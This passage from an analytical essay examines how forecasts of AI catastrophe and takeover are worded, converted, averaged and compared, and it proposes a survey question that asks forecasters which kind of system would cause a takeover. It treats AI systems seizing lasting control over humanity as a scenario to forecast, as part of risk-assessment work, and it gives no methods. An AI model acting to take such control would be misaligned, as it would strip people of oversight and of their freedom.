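Removing the "barring" condition lowers Samotsvety's 25% to about 22.5%. The larger correction is for takeovers that leave most people alive. If *d* is the share of takeovers that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, Samotsvety's answer to the tournament's question would be about 22.5% × *d*, plus some probability for misuse. Samotsvety didn't publish a value for *d*, but other people's estimates suggest a range. Wildeford estimates that everyone dies in a tenth of rogue-AI scenarios, and Christiano estimates that most people die in half of takeovers.

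| Share of takeovers that are deadly enough | Samotsvety's 25%, converted | Ratio to the superforecasters' 2.13% |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, from Wildeford | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 50%, from Christiano | 11.3% | 5.3 |
| 100% | 22.5% | 10.6 |

The wording could therefore explain nearly the whole gap or leave a factor of five unexplained. Wildeford's share is probably too low for this purpose, since a takeover that killed a fifth of humanity would meet the tournament's definition without killing everyone. Excluding misuse from the superforecasters' 2.13% would also make the unexplained gap larger. If misuse accounted for half of that figure, only about 1.1% would be comparable with a takeover estimate, and the factor of five would become more than ten.

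Who is asked matters about as much as the wording. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% for the same catastrophe, so with Christiano's share they and Samotsvety agree almost exactly. The five Samotsvety members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism gave 14% instead of 25%. Depending on which groups and what value of *d* they chose, someone could honestly report a twelvefold disagreement or none. None of these corrections shows whether the groups were worried about the same systems, because neither group was asked which system would fail.

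Professional forecasters make such comparisons too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) illustrates how much forecasts vary by setting Dario Amodei's 25% beside an expert panel's 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It describes Amodei's figure as the chance of human extinction in the next few decades, but he gave it for things going "really, really badly". The experts' figures are for an AI-related catastrophe. Amodei is very likely more worried than the experts, but readers can't tell from these figures how much more.

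### Mixing conditional and unconditional estimates

Suppose a journalist averages Samotsvety's 38% for an existential catastrophe with Ord's 10% and gets 24%. Samotsvety's 38% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, whereas Ord's 10% already accounts for the chance that AI never surpasses humanity. To make the 38% comparable, the journalist has to multiply it by an estimate of the probability that AGI arrives by 2070.

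| Source of the probability | AGI by 2070 | Samotsvety's 38%, converted | Average with Ord's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 13% | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| Tournament AI experts | 20% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Samotsvety, interpolated | 52% | 19.8% | 14.9% |
| A reader who thinks AGI is close | 90% | 34.2% | 22.1% |

The converted figures are minimums because they leave out any catastrophe in worlds where AGI hasn't arrived by 2070. Only the Samotsvety row combines one group's own answers. The 4.9% combines the superforecasters' doubts about when AGI will arrive with another group's estimate of how dangerous it will be. The superforecasters themselves gave only a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 given AGI, so the 4.9% may not reflect anyone's actual view.

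Converting Ord's estimate instead means averaging his 20% for losing control of smarter-than-human AI with Samotsvety's 38%, which gives 29%. The journalist's 24% matches neither this conditional average nor the unconditional average of about 15%.

Multiplying a conditional estimate by the probability of its condition also requires both numbers to refer to the same kind of AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) cites a Metaculus forecast of 96% for "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Samotsvety's 38% estimate of catastrophe was conditional on far more capable AI, so it would be wrong to multiply it by 96% and report a 36% risk.

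Even if AGI is certain to arrive by 2070, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 depends on when it arrives. Suppose the risk is 1% in each year after arrival. If AGI arrives in 2030, the risk by 2100 is about 50%, but if it arrives in 2069, the risk is about 27%. Both cases satisfy the condition "AGI by 2070", and the AI is equally dangerous in both. Samotsvety's question set no deadline for the catastrophe, so anyone who wants a probability by 2100 has to guess how much of the 38% falls after that year.

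Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. A reader of a post by the writer Richard Hanania points out that some optimistic forecasters are surely allowing for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology, so it would be a mistake to use their low estimates to argue that governments needn't act. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a similar point about asteroids. If people were sure to divert any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but only because they would divert it.

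The same reader doubts that anyone can define what the risk from AI would be without prevention, because companies try to make AI controllable as part of making a good product. This is a fair objection to estimates that assume no safety work. An estimate that assumes no new regulation, like Marcus Williams's 70%, is easier to interpret, but averaging it with estimates that include the chance of regulation still produces a figure with no clear meaning.

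### Spreading the risk evenly over the years

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that would put

0.38% × 8/78 = 0.039%

before 2030. Their actual median for 2030 was 0.0001%, some 390 times less. A median that small may just have been a way of writing "practically zero", so the exact ratio means little. But even if they had meant 0.001%, the even spread would be 39 times too high.

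Their answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 give a rough average risk per year for each period.

| Period | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2050–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Even spread, 2022–2100 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The superforecasters' yearly risk keeps rising, whereas the AI experts' is highest between 2030 and 2050. A single yearly figure hides both patterns. It also implies that AI is as dangerous in 2023 as in 2095, which neither group believed.

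Globaia compares AI with dams by spreading each forecast evenly over the years it covers. It converts the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' 3% to about 1 in 2,500, and compares these with the 1 in 10,000 a year that people tolerate for one existing dam. This lets readers compare forecasts with yearly safety limits, but the result depends heavily on the year. On the superforecasters' own timing, the yearly risk is about 800 times lower than the dam limit before 2030 and not far below it after 2050.

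The newer expert panel's forecasts are much closer to an even spread of risk over time. Spreading its 2% for 2050 evenly from September 2026, and counting to the end of each year, gives 0.35% by 2030, close to the 0.3% the experts gave. An even spread of the tournament's catastrophe forecasts gives the superforecasters 0.21% by 2030, about 21 times their actual answer, and the AI experts 1.4%, about four times theirs. The panel's members must think either that AI not much stronger than today's could cause a catastrophe or that much stronger AI could arrive by 2030, but their two percentages don't show which.

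A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption even for nuclear war. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* models nuclear risk with a yearly probability that changes over time and finds that this probability appears to have fallen substantially since the Cold War, though the short record leaves its current level uncertain.

### The Lancet Commission's lost years of health

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st century global threats to health, a group of 35 leaders from various fields, published its assessment of 17 threats up to 2100. Globaia reports that the Commission used the tournament's answers and a similar yearly conversion. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the Commission estimates that the world could lose about 10.4 billion years of healthy life to malicious AI by 2100, about as many as to obesity or natural pandemics.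 CNN adds that forecasters disagreed widely about AI and that the estimate is theoretical because no global AI disaster has happened.

Spreading the risk evenly does less harm to a total like this than to a forecast for 2030. A simple calculation can show how much. Assume that the world always has 9 billion people, count only extinction, and add up the years that people would otherwise have lived before 2100. If extinction is equally likely in any year from 2025, it costs each person 37.5 years on average. The AI experts' 3% then gives

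0.03 × 9 billion × 37.5 = 10.1 billion years.

Using the experts' own timing instead gives about 10.2 billion. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives 1.28 billion years with an even spread and 0.95 billion with their own timing. The timing therefore changes the result by a third at most, while the choice of forecasters changes it by a factor of eight or more. (The 10.1 billion is close to the Commission's 10.4 billion, but the Commission may have counted smaller disasters too, so this could be a coincidence.)

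The Commission calls the threat "malicious use", which makes its capability stage harder to identify. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the term covers ransomware, the design of biological weapons, and loss of control to unaligned AGI that acts on its own. A criminal can use ransomware today, while the AGI would have to be far more capable. A health ministry preparing for these threats would need to know how many of the 10.4 billion years come from each.

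The figures have already begun to change as people repeat them. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, writes that AI experts and other forecasters "collectively" put the risk of extinction at 10%, but gives no source for the figure. It matches neither group's median in the tournament, though it matches the median in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which asked different people a different question.

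### Averaging equal totals with different stages

A problem remains even when the estimates share the same event, deadline and condition. The invented Forecasters A and B both put the probability at about 10%, but A mostly fears the early stage and B the later one. Suppose a safety measure halves the chance of failure at one stage and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average |
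|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 9.8% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Half the chance of failure at the early stage | 5.9% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Half the chance of failure at the later stage | 8.9% | 5.4% | 7.1% |

Forecaster A would spend nearly all the money on the early systems and forecaster B would spend nearly all of it on the later ones, but averaging their estimates makes the two measures look almost equally useful.

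Using a different kind of average doesn't help. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of forecasters. To find the geometric mean of odds, you convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% becomes 1 to 9. You then multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back into a probability. Samotsvety combines its forecasts this way.

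| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.0001%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| 9.8%, 9.9% (A and B) | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, and hardly changes when the lowest one drops from 1% to one in a million. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds by a factor of almost twenty, although few people can tell intuitively whether a remote risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

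Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary enough that the choice of averaging method matters. Hanania reproduces a chart of expert estimates from 2022 that range from 0.1% to 100%, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the spacing were perfectly even, the arithmetic mean would be about 14% and the geometric mean of odds about 4%. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

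*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a prize competition on AI forecasts, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. In the forum discussion, a reader objected that Bates was far too confident about using a geometric mean, and Bates agreed that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means.

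The argument for the arithmetic mean is strong when somebody has to make a decision. If the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the chance of catastrophe is 10.1%, and that is the probability to plan with. The geometric mean of odds would give 2.2%. But the choice between the two means is less clear when the inputs are different people's opinions, because nobody knows how likely each person is to be right.

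The same reader asked why the essay used a geometric mean of probabilities instead of odds. Averaging the odds gives consistent answers for catastrophe and survival. With forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 7.9% for catastrophe and 76.4% for survival, which add up to only 84.3%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.4% and 90.6%, which add up to 100%.

None of these methods can recover the assumed stage, because they use only the totals. Many combinations of early and late risk add up to 9.9%, so nobody can tell from that total alone which combination A or B had in mind.

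### When a total is enough

Some decisions depend only on the total risk. A doctoral researcher on the MTAIR project, in a comment on the blog of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, says that p(doom) matters only for specific decisions, so analysts should first work out what level of risk would change each one. If a government would fund AI safety research whenever the risk this century is above 1%, it would fund the research under A's forecast, B's forecast or any average of the two. The journalist's conversion problem doesn't affect this decision either, since every answer in that table is well above 1%.

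A commenter on Hanania's post thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify very similar policies, because in either case people should try to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Either probability does seem high enough to deserve serious attention. The argument is less convincing for a measure with large downsides, such as a long moratorium, which someone might support at 17% but not at 2%.

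People also differ widely on how much risk is too much. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would want a number about a thousand times lower before using that word. Even when everybody agrees that the risk is too high, the total probability doesn't show which systems to regulate or how soon.

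### The objection that the numbers rest on nothing

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor would say that correcting the arithmetic misses the bigger problem. They think estimates of existential risk from AI are guesses and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. In September 2026 they republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* and wrote in a new preface that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

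Insurers can use records of past accidents, but a forecaster trying to convince a sceptic has no comparable record for extinction by AI. Forecasters sometimes look at animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, neither of which is much evidence of whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid should hit by combining physical theory with thousands of observed small impacts. For AI, some people have tried to estimate the computing power AGI would need from the number of computations in a human brain, but this doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of it.

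Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, the usual check on a forecaster's judgement, can't work for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. To be reasonably sure which is better, you would need roughly a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score, both standard measures of forecasting accuracy. Someone who habitually gives one-in-a-million risks a probability of 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

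Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind but are unimpressed by its results. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while another quarter gave practically zero. After reading the participants' reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the participants had no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. The two also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

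The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But those data describe current AI, and people are worried about AI at a later stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody has measured these probabilities and that a good general forecasting record does little to validate an estimate of 1% or 0.001%. But the wide range of estimates is weaker evidence for their view than it looks. Some of the spread arises because tournament participants had different systems in mind and were in effect answering different questions. That part would shrink if forecasters specified the system.

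Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident of that. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The best reply came from a reader of the 2024 essay, who argued that the same uncertainty means governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

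Narayanan and Kapoor could appeal to their essay's political principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they don't discuss possible underestimates. The principle is a respectable reason for caution about restrictions, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A government that decides against restrictions still has to decide how much to spend on safety research, which requires some view of how serious the danger is.

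Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends the probabilities as a useful addition to methods such as scenario planning, partly because they let people track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such tracking works for AI progress and deny only that it works for extinction. They support forecasts of capabilities and economic effects, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel.

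*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes an institute's project in which AI models forecast losses from AI, ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and Harford thinks these might tell us something about the larger risks.

Whether a good record of forecasting smaller losses is evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe depends on the stage of failure. The record is relevant if systems much like those behind the smaller losses could also cause a catastrophe. If only a far stronger successor could cause one, a forecaster might predict every billion-pound accident correctly and still have no tested skill at predicting extinction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a related doubt about AI forecasters. He says they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions,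 but he thinks researchers still have to find out how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts.

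## Asking forecasters for the stage directly

The easiest way to learn which AI systems forecasters are worried about would be to ask them. The large surveys and tournaments didn't ask, and Christiano is one of the few researchers to have volunteered the information, when he divided up his takeover risk in 2023. The question would have to distinguish clearly between weaker and stronger systems, and forecasters would have to be able to answer it consistently. The closest thing to a test so far is a Forecasting Research Institute study that looked for nearer-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of extinction from AI.

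### The conditional-trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that would substantially change that probability. The events and probabilities form a conditional tree, which branches at each event and has a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions.

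They ranked the questions by "value of information", which is how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer. An alarming event has little value if it almost certainly won't happen, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. Write *U* for extinction, *c* for the event in the question and *P*(*U*|*c*) for the probability of extinction if that event happens. The value is

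*V* = *P*(*c*) × *D*[*P*(*U*|*c*), *P*(*U*)] + *P*(not *c*) × *D*[*P*(*U*|not *c*), *P*(*U*)],

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probability is from the old one. McCaslin and colleagues then divide *V* by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen, so a question that settled the whole matter would score 100%.

One superforecaster's answers show how the score works. This person gave extinction a 0.1% chance, and a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or some housing and jobs. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the chance of extinction to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, half of this forecaster's extinction risk lies in futures where the shutouts occur, and the question scores 25%. The question's average score across the eight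 superforecasters who rated it was 3.55%, the highest for any question with a 2030 deadline. Without this one person, the average would have been about 0.5%.

The superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. They rated nine of the 13 as more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by about 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, which is probably not due to chance (*p* = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that result (*p* = 0.10). One platform question, whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, scored 0.00%. People on these platforms mostly choose questions because they find the answers interesting in themselves, so it isn't surprising that the answers provide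 little information about extinction.

### Questions that mark a capability level

Some of the questions the researchers tested could mark a capability stage. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated questions, but each saw only a random selection, so every expert figure below comes from four to six people. "Risk multiplied by" is the average factor by which a "yes" would change a person's probability of extinction.

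| Event and deadline | Group | Chance of "yes" | Risk multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches graduate students in an exam, 2040 | Superforecasters | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |
| | Experts | 60% | 1.4 | 4.19% |
| AI does a top executive's job, or research productivity passes its 1930 level, 2050 | Superforecasters | 21% | 1.3 | 0.26% |
| | Experts | 46% | 1.2 | 1.12% |
| No aligned AGI exists, 2070 | Superforecasters | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% |
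| | Experts | 46% | 1.5 | 14.71% |
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, 2050 | Superforecasters | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |

The exam question is the Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. The experts' average probability of extinction was about 17%, and would rise to about 24% if parity were reached by 2040. The superforecasters would stay at 0.25%. This is consistent with their earlier views, since all eight had been among the sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration, who expected powerful AI anyway.

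Multiplying the chance of "yes" by the factor by which a "yes" changes the risk gives the share of a forecaster's risk that lies in futures where the event happens. For the experts and the exam question, that share is 60% × 1.4, or 84%, so they seem to see relatively little danger in futures where AI is still failing such exams in 2040. The calculation is rough because it multiplies averages from only four people, and one extreme answer can ruin it. For the question about a million deaths, it gives 6% × 23, or 138%, which is impossible. Even if the 84% were reliable, it would show only that parity is a condition for most of the risk.

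The other two capability questions are harder to interpret because each combines different situations. "No aligned AGI", the experts' highest-scoring question, is true both of a world full of dangerous AGI and of a world with no AGI. The experts thought it made extinction more likely, while the superforecasters thought it made extinction less likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken it as a sign that AGI hadn't arrived. The question about executives would resolve "yes" even if economy-wide research productivity rose above its 1930 level for reasons unrelated to AI.

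One of the 75 questions comes close to specifying which system fails. It involves asking the heads of safety teams at four organisations, in 2030, for the probability that an HLMI trained at that time with existing methods "would lead to extinction within 20 years". This includes an event, a condition and a deadline, and it seems to identify the HLMI as the cause. But the wording also covers an HLMI that designs a superintelligence which then kills everyone. The question didn't reach the main survey. Neither did one that would have settled whether an APS system exists by asking Carlsmith whether he was at least 90% confident that one did.

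### Interviews about automated AI research

Researchers may find it easier to describe a dangerous stage in conversation than to put a number on it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The numerical surveys have no comparable result.

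However, the whole interview was about automated AI research and included a question about how much it worried the interviewees compared with other AI risks. Field and colleagues had also found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and 157 of the 182 people they invited didn't take part. The 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would name if simply asked what they feared.

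The interviewees' reasons are more useful. Seventeen described much the same progression, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project under their direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Eighteen worried that automation would amplify every other AI risk, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand, regulate or control it. Most of them therefore treated automated research as something that makes later trouble more likely. The catastrophe itself could come from the automated researcher, something it builds, or a weapon that somebody makes with its help.

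The stage was also loosely defined. Field and colleagues told interviewees to think of AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. To avoid leading people, they chose this broad wording over an existing definition that required AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Sarma and colleagues note that in February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". That model arguably meets the broad definition, but the narrower one requires much more. As with APS systems, people could agree that a stage is dangerous but disagree about whether it has begun.

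### Possible markers of a stage

A marker has to be checkable and closely tied to the danger. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought these aims conflict, because defining a threshold more precisely makes it less relevant to the risk it is meant to capture. In the conditional-trees study, for example, an expert suggested "doubling of economic growth rate due to AI" as a warning sign. In an economy that normally grows by 2% a year, that means 4%. The finished question required a year in which American or European output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, along with a fivefold increase in software and information services' share of the American economy.

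Another possible marker comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI, which is among the most demanding in use.

| Marker | A possible threshold | Who could settle it |
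|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed | Software projects that take a person several weeks | METR or another testing organisation |
| Share of AI research done by AI | More than 50% | The AI companies |
| Economic growth | World output more than 15% above its previous peak | Statistical agencies |
| The panel's definition of AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | A majority of the panel |

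METR's measure of task length is the easiest to follow from month to month. It is the length of the longest tasks that an AI completes at a set success rate, such as 80%, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. Forecasts of it can become outdated quickly. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The measure covers mainly software tasks, so it provides little evidence of whether an AI could persuade voters or run a factory. Testing for thresholds of several weeks is also slow and expensive, because someone has to find out how long people take on such projects.

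The share of AI research done by AI is closer to what Field and colleagues' interviewees feared. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if it passed 50%, governments should reconsider plans that assume AGI is a long way off. But it is unclear what the 50% would measure, since AI could write half the code without choosing any of the experiments. Even if AI did half of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would only go twice as fast. In general, a share *s* multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − *s*), so the tenfold boost that one interviewee proposed as a milestone would require 90%. The companies are also the only ones with good data, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it while they are competing and worried about regulation.

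Agencies already publish growth figures, and comparing output with its previous peak avoids counting a rebound from a recession. But growth figures would lag behind capability. A company could build a system far beyond human ability and keep it for its own use, with little effect on world output that year. If that system took over, the catastrophe would come before growth figures showed that "transformative AI" had arrived, so a forecaster's probability conditional on transformative AI would leave out one of the worst cases.

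The panel's definition has a similar gap. An AI counts as AGI only if it beats the 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 standard, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that surpassed everyone at science but was a mediocre therapist wouldn't qualify. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies not to release models that could do AI research, and an unreleased model wouldn't be AGI under this definition however capable it was.

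The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Because the definition is so strict, dangerous AI could exist for years before these dates. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute also describes AGI as AI that beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This description is stricter than the definition about the level of performance but looser about the range of tasks, so panelists could reasonably disagree about when to vote yes.

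### Objections to asking for a stage

AI doesn't improve evenly, so one system can be at several stages at once. An interviewee from a start-up described models as "spiky", excellent at mathematics and much weaker at creative writing. This is a good reason not to ask forecasters to place a system at one of six stages. Unevenness is less of a problem for a single line with an explicit test, because every system either passes or fails. However, the weaker group will include some very uneven systems, such as one that is superhuman at hacking but poor at most other things. A forecaster worried about such a system can say so in a sentence. The same interviewee thought AI would struggle to improve itself while it had serious weaknesses, because it would get stuck wherever it lacked skill. If that's right, the very uneven systems will mostly be on the weaker side of the line.

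People who expect a fast takeoff could object that a forecaster's split between two stages only weeks apart would be close to arbitrary. Researchers disagree about whether progress will be that fast. Of two interviewees at leading AI companies, one compared self-improving AI to an event horizon beyond which he couldn't see, while the other expected the change to be gradual. Sixteen of the 25 interviews included technical reasons for doubting explosive growth. Survey designers can't assume the answer, but they can ask forecasters separately how long they expect the gap to be. If a forecaster says "three weeks", readers can ignore the split and concentrate on whatever starts the process, which is probably automated AI research.

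The objection about false precision has the most evidence. McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters rated most of the questions quickly, spending about a minute on each, and then more carefully in the main survey two months later. For the 2030 questions, the two sets of ratings had almost no correlation (0.03). A question about AI revenue scored zero from everyone who rated it quickly, but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Ratings of the questions about later years were much more stable overall, though probably in large part because one person gave the same question a very high score both times.

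Breaking a forecast into parts may also change the total. Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for 16 combinations of four events, and the group's probability of extinction was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% before. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or news from the intervening months caused this.

These results are a strong argument against asking for 16 numbers or taking any of the numbers literally, but a weaker argument for asking for only one. If a forecaster's estimate quadruples when they think it through, the original figure was imprecise, and only the extra questions revealed that. Asking about separate parts also exposes some mistakes. Forecasters in the study often gave answers implying that extinction together with some event was more likely than extinction overall, and the survey software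 asked them to revise. Answers to a stage question can also be useful even if they are quite inaccurate. Forecasters A and B, who put about four fifths and less than a tenth of their risk at the early stage, could each be off by 20 percentage points and still clearly disagree. But nobody has tested whether real forecasters' answers would be that stable.

### A model question

The following question uses the panel's list of occupations but not its requirements on price and availability. It compares AI with the best human experts so that the threshold is near superintelligence. It uses "better" instead of the usual definition's "far better" because judges could disagree about what counts as "far".

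*How likely is an AI takeover by the end of 2050, and what kind of system would be responsible?*

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not anyone dies. Leave out cases in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. |
| Deadline | Humanity loses any realistic chance of regaining control by 31 December 2050, even if the worst effects come later. |
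| Condition | None. Allow for the chance that nobody builds a system capable of this, and for whatever precautions you expect people to take. |
| Stage | Divide your probability according to the system whose behaviour makes the loss irreversible. A system is above the line if it is better than the best human experts at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Include systems that companies keep to themselves. If several systems are responsible, go by the most capable one without which people could have regained control. |

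An invented forecaster might answer as follows. The middle column makes it possible to convert the answer into a conditional estimate.

| System responsible | Chance that such a system exists by the end of 2050 | Chance that it causes a takeover by then |
|---|---|---|
| Below the line | 100% | 2% |
| Above the line | 50% | 6% |

This forecaster's total is 8%, of which 6 percentage points come from systems above the line. The forecaster gives those systems a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, so the risk if they arrive is 6% divided by 50%, or 12%. A reader who accepts the 12% but puts the chance of arrival at 80% can replace the 6% with 9.6%, which makes the total 11.6%.
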